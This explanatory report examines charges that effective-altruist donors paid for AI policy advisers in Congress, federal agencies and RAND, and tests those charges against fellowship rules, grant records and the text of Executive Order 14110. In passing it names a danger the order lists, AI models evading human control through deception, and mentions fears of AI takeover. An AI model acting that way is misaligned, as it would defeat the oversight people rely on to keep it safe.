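# Charges of effective-altruist influence over AI policy staff in Washington and London

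## What is effective altruism, and why do outside donors pay for government advisers?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how time and money can do the most good. Some members give priority to risks from advanced AI, and donors who share that priority have paid for research on those risks and for the salaries of policy advisers. In 2023 and 2024 journalists reported that these donors had paid to place advisers in Congress, federal agencies, think tanks and the British government's AI bodies. They also reported that the advisers were steering policy towards catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death, loss of human control or human extinction. Critics objected that this drew attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and fraud. The dispute was still going on in September 2026, when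 officials in the Trump administration attacked the movement by name.

### From malaria to AI

Effective altruism started as advice about charity. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. The idea was to treat giving as a calculation of lives saved, or good done, per dollar, according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the movement grew in the 2010s through universities, philanthropy and online communities, and that its causes then included malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare.

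The same arithmetic led some members to AI. With about eight billion people alive, a grant that lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. "Longtermists", who hold that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority, also count people not yet born, which makes the total enormous. The weak point is the one-in-a-million figure, which nobody can measure the way a charity can measure deaths from malaria.

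These members saw AI as a likely source of such a catastrophe. Forlini writes that many believe advanced AI has a good chance of destroying humanity unless someone finds a way to keep it obedient to human instructions and values. A good number went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable systems. The movement has therefore both warned about the AI industry and supplied it with staff, which is one reason its critics disagree over whose side it is on.

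EA's reputation suffered badly when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been EA's leading representative. But Scribner dates the damage from his later fraud conviction. Bankman-Fried was on trial in October 2023, when American reporters began tracing advisers' pay to EA donors.

Outside donors paid for the advisers. The main funder linked to EA is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. TYT (2023), an online news programme that read from the original POLITICO report on air, named Open Philanthropy's principal donors as Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The organisation also reportedly gave $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. Open Philanthropy publicly named the 15 people in the first class of its Technology Policy Fellowship, who were to work on AI or biosecurity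 in agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted in November 2023 that it was also the first funder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the nonprofit at the centre of the later reports.

### Why Congress borrows technical staff

In 1974 Congress set up its own body of technical advisers, the nonpartisan Office of Technology Assessment, which analysed subjects from acid rain to the accuracy of polygraph tests. Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House, closed it in 1995. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, an opinion column that argues for rebuilding the office, Max Moran (2026) writes that Congress now has few trustworthy sources on technology besides the industry itself. Six of the largest technology companies together employ two lobbyists for every three members of Congress.

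The gap has lasted well into the AI boom. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, reported that as of October 2026 no member of the House appeared to employ an aide who worked only on AI. In a typical office, one aide handles AI along with several other subjects and gets technical knowledge from committee staff, most of whom the majority party hires. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who sits on none of the committees most relevant to major AI bills, was recruiting what looked like the first exception. Irwin's finding covers only people whom members employ directly, so it excludes any fellows paid by outside organizations.

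Outside bodies have long filled such gaps. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026), a list for people who want to work there, has close to a hundred entries, including some repeats and some internships. It includes Horizon and TechCongress, another programme for technologists. Most of the science sponsors are learned societies, such as the American Chemical Society and the American Meteorological Society. Other sponsors are more openly political, such as the Congressional Progressive Caucus Center and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. It is therefore not unusual on Capitol Hill for a donor with views to pay for a fellow. Most fellows stay about a year and earn far less than permanent staff, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that has studied hundreds of these arrangements. It also found one fellow who worked in the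 Senate for almost four years while an engineers' association paid $120,000 a year.

Because specialists are scarce, a whole congressional office can come to rely on one for advice. This makes a fellowship good value for a donor who wants Congress to understand a technology, and it is also why it matters who is paying.

### Which rules allow it

Press accounts have usually cited the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the legal basis for these arrangements. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a *Fortune* newsletter that summarised POLITICO's reporting, wrote that the act lets nonprofits cover the salaries of fellows on Capitol Hill or in the federal government. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* gives the same explanation. It is sound for the executive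 branch but appears to be wrong for the offices of members and committees of Congress.

The Act allows an employee of an eligible outside organisation to work temporarily for a "Federal agency". Title 5 of the U.S. Code defines that term to cover executive agencies, military departments, the courts and a few legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. It does not list members' offices or congressional committees. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human-resources agency, may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's office has little in common with the legislative bodies already listed. Both chambers admit outside-paid fellows under their own ethics rules.

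In March 1977 the US House of Representatives banned "unofficial office accounts", meaning private money for official work, after a reform commission concluded that no private party could properly pay for the House's business. Two months later a select committee ruled that donated labour was no different from donated money, but made an exception for fellowships that mainly educate the fellow and give no undue advantage to special interests. A 1990 letter to members, included in the House Ethics Committee's *Guidance on Intern, Volunteer, and Fellow Programs* (2022), sets out the terms. An outside employer may keep paying the fellow. Members may choose their fellows but may not raise money for them or give them work that directly or indirectly benefits the sponsor.

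The House Ethics Committee's manual *Volunteers, Interns, Fellows, and Detailees* (2022) gives the example of a scientist whose drug company keeps paying her while she spends a year with the Science Committee. The Science Committee may accept her as long as she does not work on legislation that will directly benefit the company. The House tells paid fellows to follow the same rules as its employees, but according to the manual, it technically cannot enforce those rules against people it does not employ. Members have broken such rules before. In the 1990s an ethics subcommittee found that a paid employee of an outside organisation had served as an unofficial policy adviser to Gingrich, the Speaker who closed the technology office.

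The Senate has a similar ban and exception, but requires more paperwork. Under the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, the supervising senator must decide whether a programme is mainly for the fellow's education, and a fellow may not work on issues related to the interests of the outside entity funding the programme. Rule 41, in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, requires full-time fellows who stay more than 90 days to accept the Senate's code of conduct in writing. If an outsider pays a fellow for more than four weeks, the supervisor must report the source and amount at the start, every quarter and at the end.

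In practice, the reports are often incomplete. *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, Tim Stretton's testimony to a House committee during the pandemic, describes a review of 2,014 Senate forms filed since 1988. About 16% did not identify who paid the fellow, and about 17% omitted the amount. Some forms named an intermediary but not the organisation that provided the money. Stretton also told the committee that the House kept no records of fellows, so anyone checking who paid for advisers there must rely largely on what sponsors choose to publish.

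Executive agencies work under the 1970 Act, which has tighter controls on paper. According to OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, the agency must certify that a nonprofit is eligible and sign a written agreement. The person must have worked for the nonprofit for at least 90 days in a career position. An assignment lasts up to two years and can be extended by two more, and the agency may pay all, some or none of the cost. Federal conflict-of-interest law applies, including the criminal ban on assignees taking part in matters in which their home organisation has a financial interest.

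Agencies vary widely in how much they rely on the Act. *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that people on such assignments made up less than 1% of the civilian workforce at the four agencies it examined. It added that OPM lacks the data to know how often the government as a whole uses the scheme. *Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024) found that they filled nearly one in eight full-time positions at the National Science Foundation in 2022. Cui and colleagues accept that outside pay raises fair questions about accountability, but they argue that in some cases the work would otherwise not get done. Think tanks are private employers, so they need no special authority.

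The arrangement in Congress rests on an exception to a ban, and the press's mistake about the Act matters because it makes the arrangement look as though a statute had settled it. The exception is based on the assumption that the fellow benefits, yet people who defend technical fellowships usually argue that Congress benefits, because it lacks the expertise. Stretton holds to the official theory that fellowships exist to educate fellows and that offices should not treat fellows as free labour.

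A second difficulty is defining a sponsor's "interest". The rules are easy to apply to a drug company. They are harder to apply to a foundation that believes AI could kill everyone, which has no product to protect but cares what Congress does about AI. If only financial interests count, a fellow whose salary comes from such a foundation can work on AI bills freely. If convictions count too, the fellow should avoid the subject the office needs help with, and so should many of the fellows sponsored by scientific societies and advocacy groups. Stretton leans towards the stricter reading and calls it harmful to fund a fellow with the intent of pushing a particular policy perspective. Horizon's answer, in the Washington Examiner, is that its programme does not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for ideology.

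### Four claims in one story

Lazzaro's summary of POLITICO's report presents four separate claims within a few paragraphs: Open Philanthropy pays fellows, the fellows are "directly influencing AI policy", critics fear that Congress will neglect rules that would restrict technology firms, and readers should watch for "commercial motives". Each claim needs its own evidence.

Grant announcements, staff biographies and Senate forms can establish that the money and the ties exist, but these records are incomplete. Open Philanthropy's own notice confirms part of this.

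It is much harder to establish whether the advisers changed policy. That would take evidence that a bill or an order would have read differently without them, and the fact that a fellow was working in an office is not enough. Members of Congress choose their own fellows, so a senator's existing worry about catastrophic risk may have led the senator to choose an adviser who shared it.

Even if the advisers did change policy, it would still be unclear whether the change served the AI companies or drew attention away from present harms. Critics who suspect the companies speak of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose office hosted one of the fellows, had recently unveiled plans to license AI. A licence could burden the largest developers or keep out their smaller rivals, and knowing who paid the fellow does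 not settle which. To support the charge that present harms were pushed aside, critics would also need a reason to think that Congress would otherwise have acted on discrimination or privacy.

The remaining claim is that the arguments about catastrophic risk are unsound. Few people state it as a conclusion from the funding, but it has considerable political influence. Forlini reports that opponents of regulation attack EA to discredit the wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation, and President Trump has called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. Whether people can keep control of very capable AI systems depends on how those systems behave and how well the methods for controlling them work, and payroll records contain no evidence about either.

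## What was reported about the fellows in Congress, and what do the records show?

POLITICO's report of October 2023 named the offices where fellows worked, so readers could check much of it against public records. According to Lazzaro's summary in *Fortune*, Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, both Republicans, each had one of these fellows. They were the three main partners of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, in his inquiry into how to regulate AI. The fellow in Senator Blumenthal's office came directly from OpenAI. Others worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

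POGO's Tim Stretton called the arrangement a conflict of interest. The Washington Examiner quoted him as saying the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress", where they might write the laws for their own field. That description fits the fellow from OpenAI but fits the others less well, because Open Philanthropy is a foundation and sells no AI, although its donors have ties to the industry. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a news service that retold POLITICO's report, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, led a fundraising round for Asana, the software company that Moskovitz co-founded. Stretton also objected more broadly that a funder's convictions count as an interest, and this objection does not depend on those ties.

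### Where the fellows worked

Open Philanthropy listed the host of each fellow in the first class, which started in 2022. Ten of the 15 went to think tanks, three to executive agencies, and two to Congress. One of the two in Congress worked for Heinrich and the other for the Senate Commerce Committee's subcommittee on space and science. The agency fellows went to the Pentagon's policy office, the cybersecurity agency within Homeland Security, and the Department of Health and Human Services.

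This list confirms four of the nine placements in Lazzaro's summary: Heinrich, Senate Commerce, Defense and Homeland Security. The other five presumably came from the second class, which started work in the summer of 2023. The Daily Caller News Foundation cites Horizon's website for the fellow in Blumenthal's office. In its replies to the press, Horizon defends the placements and does not dispute that they took place.

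The report's wording is less well supported. Lazzaro describes all the fellows as working there when the report came out, but the Daily Caller News Foundation's version refers to "current and former" fellows at the departments and committees. The difference matters for any claim about influence because someone who left in the spring could not have advised on a bill in the autumn. Not every fellow worked on AI, either. Two of the first class went to the Center for Health Security. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that another helped run the government's free Covid-19 test programme.

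Lazzaro also wrote that Open Philanthropy was wielding influence "covertly". That is hard to reconcile with a public list of names, or with Horizon's announcement of its new fellows on social media two months before POLITICO's report. The money was harder to trace. Open Philanthropy said in its 2021 call for applicants that it would pay some fellows directly and others through a think tank or partner organisation, so a senator's disclosure form could list the intermediary but not the foundation. POGO found this kind of gap in the Senate's files.

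### Who paid Horizon

Open Philanthropy first recommended $2,869,940 as the budget for the first class of Horizon fellows. It covered the fellows, some of their hosts and the cost of running the programme, which Zwetsloot led before Horizon had its own legal entity. The Washington Examiner calls this $2.9 million Horizon's seed funding, but the grants to launch Horizon itself came later.

The largest recorded grant was $11,837,990 in general support from Good Ventures, the foundation that Moskovitz and Tuna run. The Washington Examiner dates it to 2023, but Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile based on tax filings, puts Horizon's total contributions in that calendar year at only $3.9 million. GrantExec's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists the grant beside total assets of $5.86 billion, the same total that Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation or Section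 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation* gives for the year from July 2022 to June 2023. Horizon therefore probably booked most of the grant in 2022. The grant would have covered nearly three years of Horizon's spending at the 2023 rate of about $4.2 million a year.

In that return Good Ventures answered "No" when asked whether it had tried to influence legislation. The answer is self-reported and covers only the foundation's own conduct, so it is little evidence of what fellows did once they reached an office. The grant's label, "general support", helps Horizon's defence more, because it means that, on paper, Good Ventures did not tie the money to particular fellows, offices or subjects.

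Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its "many donors" span the ideological spectrum. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, another profile drawn from tax filings, lists 11 institutions that gave $30.1 million between 2022 and 2024. Grouping them by type gives a different impression:

| Source of grants to Horizon, 2022–2024 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund | $11.9 million | 39.7% |
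| Five sponsors of donor-advised funds | $17.7 million | 58.8% |
| Four other foundations and charities | $0.5 million | 1.5% |

A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor pays money in, takes the tax deduction and later recommends where the charity should send it. Public filings normally name the charity rather than the donor, so the people behind that 59% could be conservatives, effective altruists, or both. The Chronicle of Philanthropy named two other supporters in 2023, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. The Amado foundation gave $25,000 over two years. No grant under the Lonsdale name appears in Grantable's list, perhaps because the money passed through a donor-advised fund.

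Horizon has many donors, but the filings cannot show whether a meaningful share of its budget comes from donors across the spectrum. Horizon could settle this by publishing its donors' names and how much each gave.

Good Ventures also funded some of the hosts. Its largest grant that year, $17.9 million, went to Georgetown University for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that took one of the first fellows and had previously employed Zwetsloot. Horizon relies on the host to direct each fellow's work, which is a weaker safeguard when the same donor funds both the fellow and the host. This problem does not arise in a senator's office, which is publicly funded.

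### Who got in

In its 2021 call for applicants, Open Philanthropy sought people with an interest, experience or expertise in "the long-term societal impacts" of AI, biosecurity and related technologies. Open Philanthropy described managing those impacts as one of its top priorities. The 2022 call, now on the funder's website as Coefficient Giving's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, used the same criterion. It also recommended articles by 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation, on jobs in AI policy and on catastrophic biological risks. It was for placements starting in 2023, so both classes that POLITICO could have been writing about appear to have applied under this criterion.

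The test concerns a subject rather than a conclusion about it, so someone who thought the fear of AI catastrophe was overblown could pass, and an economist who studied automation might have passed easily. Still, people who care enough about the long-term effects of AI to change careers are more likely than most to be worried about them, so a programme can end up with a class of mostly worried people even if it doesn't score applicants on their opinions.

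In later advertisements, Horizon dropped its founder's vocabulary and looked for applicants more widely, while still advertising where effective altruists would see it. *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*, posted on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a popular subject, asked for "demonstrated interest in emerging technology" and did not mention the long term in its list of requirements. An EA website carried the 2025 call under the heading *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. By the following summer, Binghamton University's careers office was circulating the next call as *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

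There is also some doubt about who chose the early fellows. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told POLITICO that the foundation "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows". The Daily Caller News Foundation repeated the remark and added Levine's explanation that Horizon's team had begun as consultants to Open Philanthropy. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the relationship had been hands-off from the beginning.

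The calls for applicants give a different impression, because they are written in Open Philanthropy's name throughout, with a promise that "we" will introduce applicants to hiring managers. Under their terms, renewing a fellowship requires agreement between the fellow, the host and Open Philanthropy. Both accounts could be accurate if the consultants did the work and wrote in their client's name. Correspondence and scoring sheets from 2021 and 2022 would show how much the foundation's own staff took part, but neither organisation has published them.

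### How Horizon compares with other programmes

In 2025, the Washington Examiner counted nine fellows whom Horizon had placed in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones. Well over 10,000 people work for the members and committees of Congress, so even if all 15 fellows had served at the same time, they would have made up less than 0.2% of the staff. Most of Horizon's fellows worked elsewhere, since its network had more than 85 members that year.

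Head counts are a poor measure of influence, however, because the fellows in POLITICO's report worked for the senators who were writing the policy. A better question is who else was advising those senators.

Schumer's three partners, Senators Young, Heinrich and Rounds, had several other advisers. According to Axios' *Republican AI staffers to watch* (2023), two permanent staff members led Young's work on AI. One was a legislative director with more than three years in the post, and the other was an assistant who had worked for Young since his time in the House. A mathematician on a fellowship from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large scientific society, was helping them research options and draft legislation. The law firm Akin Gump reported in *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) that AAAS had placed six AI fellows in the Senate, including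 one with Heinrich and one with Rounds. The fellows' former employers included Microsoft, Meta and Google. All three senators therefore had help from AAAS, and Horizon was not the only route from a technology company to a senator's staff.

TechCongress has supplied far more people to Congress than Horizon has. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) puts its total at 130 fellows, of whom 35 later took staff jobs. Its 2026 class had 15 fellows, the same as the total number of congressional placements the Washington Examiner counted. According to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*, the fellows advise on subjects including AI, data privacy, export controls and energy.

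These programmes overlap with Horizon, so they make a poor control group for testing whether its fellows behaved differently. Cause IQ's profile shows Horizon giving $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS. An objection to the source of Horizon's money would therefore also apply to some of the funding of the programmes usually treated as the respectable comparison. Under Open Philanthropy's 2021 call, congressional fellows were to train with an unnamed "institutional partner", and Horizon fellows joined the TechCongress orientation for 2026. The same person may appear in two programmes' lists.

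Demand for fellows may also help explain how they ended up with Schumer's group. According to Open Philanthropy's call, TechCongress received seven offers for each fellow it had selected in 2020, and about 100 congressional offices wanted one of 30 AAAS fellows in 2019. With seven offers, a fellow who cares about AI can pick the senator who matters most on AI. That could have produced the pattern POLITICO found without anyone at Open Philanthropy arranging it. The high demand also weakens the defence that members of Congress choose their own advisers, because the fellows do much of the choosing.

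Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment by a charity evaluator, found that every fellow who had finished the programme by then had stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge counts this as success, while the Washington Examiner presents it as a way for Horizon's influence to outlast the fellowship. Once an office hires a former fellow, taxpayers pay the salary and the donor loses the influence that came with paying it, but the former fellow's opinions may well be unchanged.

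### Which of Horizon's replies can be checked?

Horizon says that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and lets hosts direct fellows' work. Outsiders can check the first claim fairly well by searching its publications for endorsements of bills. According to tax filings summarised by Cause IQ, its main activities are the fellowship and written guidance for people moving into public service, neither of which requires a position on legislation.

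Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon also has a policy of refusing money from donors who appear to want "specific policy outcomes". Outsiders cannot tell how strictly Horizon applies this policy without knowing which donors it has turned away. The policy also does not cover the more likely kind of influence. Open Philanthropy's stated aim was to help people who shared its interests gain experience in government, because it believed that government policy would shape AI. A donor can have that aim without wanting any particular bill, so the policy would not exclude it.

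The best public evidence of the fellows' ideology is what they write. The Washington Examiner reports that some have published essays criticising the apocalyptic arguments of some effective altruists and opposing overly burdensome regulation of AI. It gives no titles or numbers, so the essays could reflect the views of many fellows or only two, but even two would show that the programme does not exclude sceptics. Cause IQ lists Michael Kratsios, a technology official in both Trump administrations, as a Horizon board member. If the entry is correct, Horizon's leadership extended well beyond EA circles, though a board member may have no say in selecting fellows.

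The party split is easier to verify because it depends on a list of offices. It counts against the idea that Horizon works for the Democrats, to whom Moskovitz and Tuna have given most of their political money. But it is not evidence against a single-issue campaign, since anyone who wanted Congress to act on AI would need votes from both parties.

Horizon has given different accounts of who directs the fellows' work. In 2023 Zwetsloot said that the fellow and the host decided together what the fellow would work on. In 2025 Horizon told the Washington Examiner that the fellows' work was "entirely driven by their host organization". The earlier account is more believable, because a specialist who works out the options for an office has some influence over the choice, even when the senator makes the decision. Supervisors, colleagues and the fellows themselves could describe how this worked in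 a given office better than Horizon could, since Horizon says it stays out of the work.

### Senator Banks and the chip bill

In 2025 the Washington Examiner linked the GAIN AI Act to the office of Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow. Banks introduced the bill that August. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. Senators then added it to their version of the annual defence bill. During the fellowship, Banks's office had also worked with the office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China.

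Many effective altruists support limits on chip exports to China. The Washington Examiner also found two Horizon profiles of other fellows that mention export controls. One had worked for the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the other for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers the controls. Horizon's fellows had worked on the subject, and one of them had worked for the bill's sponsor, but showing that this fellow influenced the bill would require much more evidence.

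The Washington Examiner places the fellow in Banks's office when the office was writing the Nvidia letters, which came before the bill. It does not report whether the fellow was still there when drafting of the bill began. It is also unclear who proposed the idea and who wrote the text. Early drafts, emails with the Senate's legislative lawyers or a colleague's account could show this. The Washington Examiner asked Banks's office whether the fellow had played a part and got no answer.

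Even if the fellow wrote some of the bill, Banks might have introduced much the same one without a fellow. National security hawks have their own reasons to favour export controls, as the Washington Examiner itself points out, and Warren's office had endorsed the same concerns about Nvidia. Export controls were also a common assignment for congressional fellows. Two House committees had TechCongress fellows working on the issue in 2025, according to that year's edition of TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*. Evidence of what Banks wanted before the fellow arrived would help show how much the fellow influenced the bill. If Banks had already asked for a chip bill, a fellow who drafted one was doing what the office had asked.

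The accusation also needs a connection between the bill and the donors' aims, and that connection is stronger for some versions of the accusation than for others. Many effective altruists support limiting China's access to chips, but the bill decides who gets to buy chips first and places no safety duties on the American companies that use them. The bill also fits poorly with the claim that the fellows serve OpenAI, because Altman had argued that American firms were not short of high-end chips.

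A better test would cover many offices. Researchers could list the AI bills and letters from each office before and after a fellow arrived, then compare them with those from offices that asked for a fellow but did not get one. There were many such offices in 2019, when AAAS had about 70 more requests than fellows. With 15 Horizon placements, the test could detect only a large effect, but it would separate the fellow's influence from the interest in AI that led the office to ask for one.

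## What was alleged about RAND, the executive order and the US AI Safety Institute?

In December 2023 POLITICO reported that staff at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, had helped to draft President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million that year. Other outlets and a letter from Senator Ted Cruz repeated the report, but their versions differ on how much of the order RAND wrote. The charge is easier to test than the one against the fellows, because a RAND researcher gave the Senate six written proposals six weeks before Biden signed the order.

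Two related disputes concerned the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had just set up within NIST to test advanced models. Members of Congress questioned how the institute would choose outside researchers to fund. Then, in March 2024, a news report described a staff revolt over the expected hiring of Paul Christiano, a researcher with ties to effective altruism.

### What the order required

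Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) covers civil rights, privacy, workers and competition as well as safety. The argument over RAND is about section 4, on safety and security.

The main reporting duties in section 4 applied to companies developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model". The order defines this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that is good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. Its three examples are making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. Evading control is the danger most closely associated with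 EA, while security agencies already dealt with weapons and hacking.

The Commerce Department had 90 days to make these companies start reporting to the government. Its authority came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Each company had to describe its training plans and how it protected the training from sophisticated attackers. It had to report who held the model's weights, the trained parameters that let anyone with a copy run the model, and how it protected them. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous.

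Until the department wrote its own definition, these duties applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Companies also had to report the location and power of any computing cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Running at full speed, such a cluster would take about 12 days to reach 10²⁶ operations.

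These provisions required disclosure. The order directed NIST to write guidelines for red-team tests, but it did not require models to achieve any particular result, and section 4 gave no official the power to stop a release.

### How the charge grew

The fullest version of the charge is in a letter that Cruz sent to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, in September 2024 as part of an attack on the Biden administration's AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024), on which Cruz was then the senior Republican, published the letter. Citing POLITICO, Cruz wrote that a few days before Biden signed the order, Matheny had "openly admitted" that RAND had helped to draft it. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. By Cruz's account, POLITICO had found that RAND did more than that. Its senior information scientist and others gave the White House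 "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. Senior information scientist was the job title of Jeff Alstott, the researcher who had testified to the Senate.

According to a VentureBeat summary that December, the POLITICO article called Matheny and Alstott "well-known effective altruists". It also noted that they had worked together at the White House science office and the National Security Council before joining RAND in 2022. They were therefore advising an administration they had only recently left, and it would probably have listened to them whoever was funding RAND.

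Some retellings made the claim stronger. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) describes RAND as "drafting the final documents", which is more than Cruz alleged. The Daily Beast corrected a March 2024 article that had said RAND drafted the order, and the amended version says RAND helped to "consult and guide" it.

White House staff could accept, cut or rewrite whatever RAND sent them, so supplying a draft would not have let RAND decide what the president signed.

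### Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND

In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million "to be spent at RAND President Jason Matheny's discretion", according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023). Matheny used it to start a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. Open Philanthropy gave another $10.5 million on the same terms in October, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023). The two gifts make up the $16 million that Cruz cited.

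The gifts continued after the controversy. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* list two gifts of $2.5 million each. Open Philanthropy also announced $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, apparently the centre that Alstott directs according to Cruz's letter. A separate Open Philanthropy gift paid for biosecurity work.

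| Award date | Amount | What Matheny assigned it to |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Policy training programme; research fund |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training programme; research fund; RAND's graduate school; a centre for China studies |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training programme; research fund |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 |
| Undated, after July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
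| Undated | $14 million | Biosecurity research and training |

These six gifts total $41 million, all for Matheny to spend at his discretion. The full amount is probably higher, because Open Philanthropy also mentions support in July 2024 without saying how much. The relationship began before the interest in AI. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* describes an earlier project on whether the state should legalise marijuana.

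RAND as a whole did not depend on this money. ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future* puts its revenue at more than $350 million a year, so the 2023 gifts would have been less than 5% of one year's income even if RAND had spent them all at once. But a small share of RAND's budget can be most of what one of its centres has to spend. VentureBeat found that Open Philanthropy had helped fund a RAND report on how to protect model weights and RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats and emerging technologies.

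As with Horizon's general support, the terms are evidence against payment for particular work. They are weaker evidence that RAND's advice was independent of its donor, because a funder has little need to instruct someone whose judgement it already trusts. Open Philanthropy said it made its 2024 gift because it had been impressed by Matheny's earlier work in government and at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which he founded.

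Open Philanthropy made the October gift in the month that Biden signed the order, so the April gift is much more likely to have paid for any work on the draft. The April gift's research fund was meant to produce information that policymakers needed, which could well include advice to the White House. RAND's time sheets would show whether the fund paid anyone who worked on the order.

Cruz also objected to RAND's ties with AI companies. Matheny was one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members can choose some of the company's directors and have no financial stake in it. Tasha McCauley, an adjunct researcher at RAND, sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Cruz's letter wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm of these AI companies". Its main donors are Moskovitz and Tuna. Cruz also wrote as if Matheny were still a trustee in September 2024, but VentureBeat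 had reported that his term would end on 31 December 2023.

In October 2023, however, Matheny did hold that position at Anthropic, while RAND was advising on reporting duties that would apply to the company. This is a better reason for concern than the gifts. How serious it was depends on whether Matheny took part in the advising himself.

### Alstott's six recommendations

Cruz's strongest evidence is that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations Alstott made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, warned that without safeguards AI would eventually let a lone attacker cause a pandemic that killed millions. He wanted the government to oversee the hardware, training and release of powerful models, and to tighten controls on gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order.

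| Alstott's proposal | What section 4 of the order did | How close? |
|---|---|---|
| Make operators report clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips, secure them, and identify customers running very large computations | Made companies report clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second; told Commerce to propose identity checks and reports for foreign cloud customers | Close on reporting; foreign customers only; no security standard |
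| Make developers protect models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations from theft | Made developers report how they protect models above the same threshold | Same number, weaker duty |
| Have independent assessors check models before, during and after training, and hold back unsafe ones | Made developers report red-team results; told NIST to write testing guidelines | No independent check required; no power to hold back a model |
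| Create a safe harbour where companies and government can share safety problems | Nothing equivalent | Absent |
| Make suppliers of synthetic genes and synthesis machines identify their customers | Told officials to encourage customer screening, and federal research funders to require purchases from suppliers that comply | Indirect |
| Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | Included sequence screening in the same scheme, with no minimum length | Indirect |

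Cruz is right about the subject matter of most of the six, but the order adopted none of them in full, and section 4 contains no safe harbour. The biggest difference is over independent assessment. Alstott compared such assessment to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches. If a model failed, its release could have been delayed until the developer fixed the problem. Under the order, a developer could report an alarming test result and release the model anyway.

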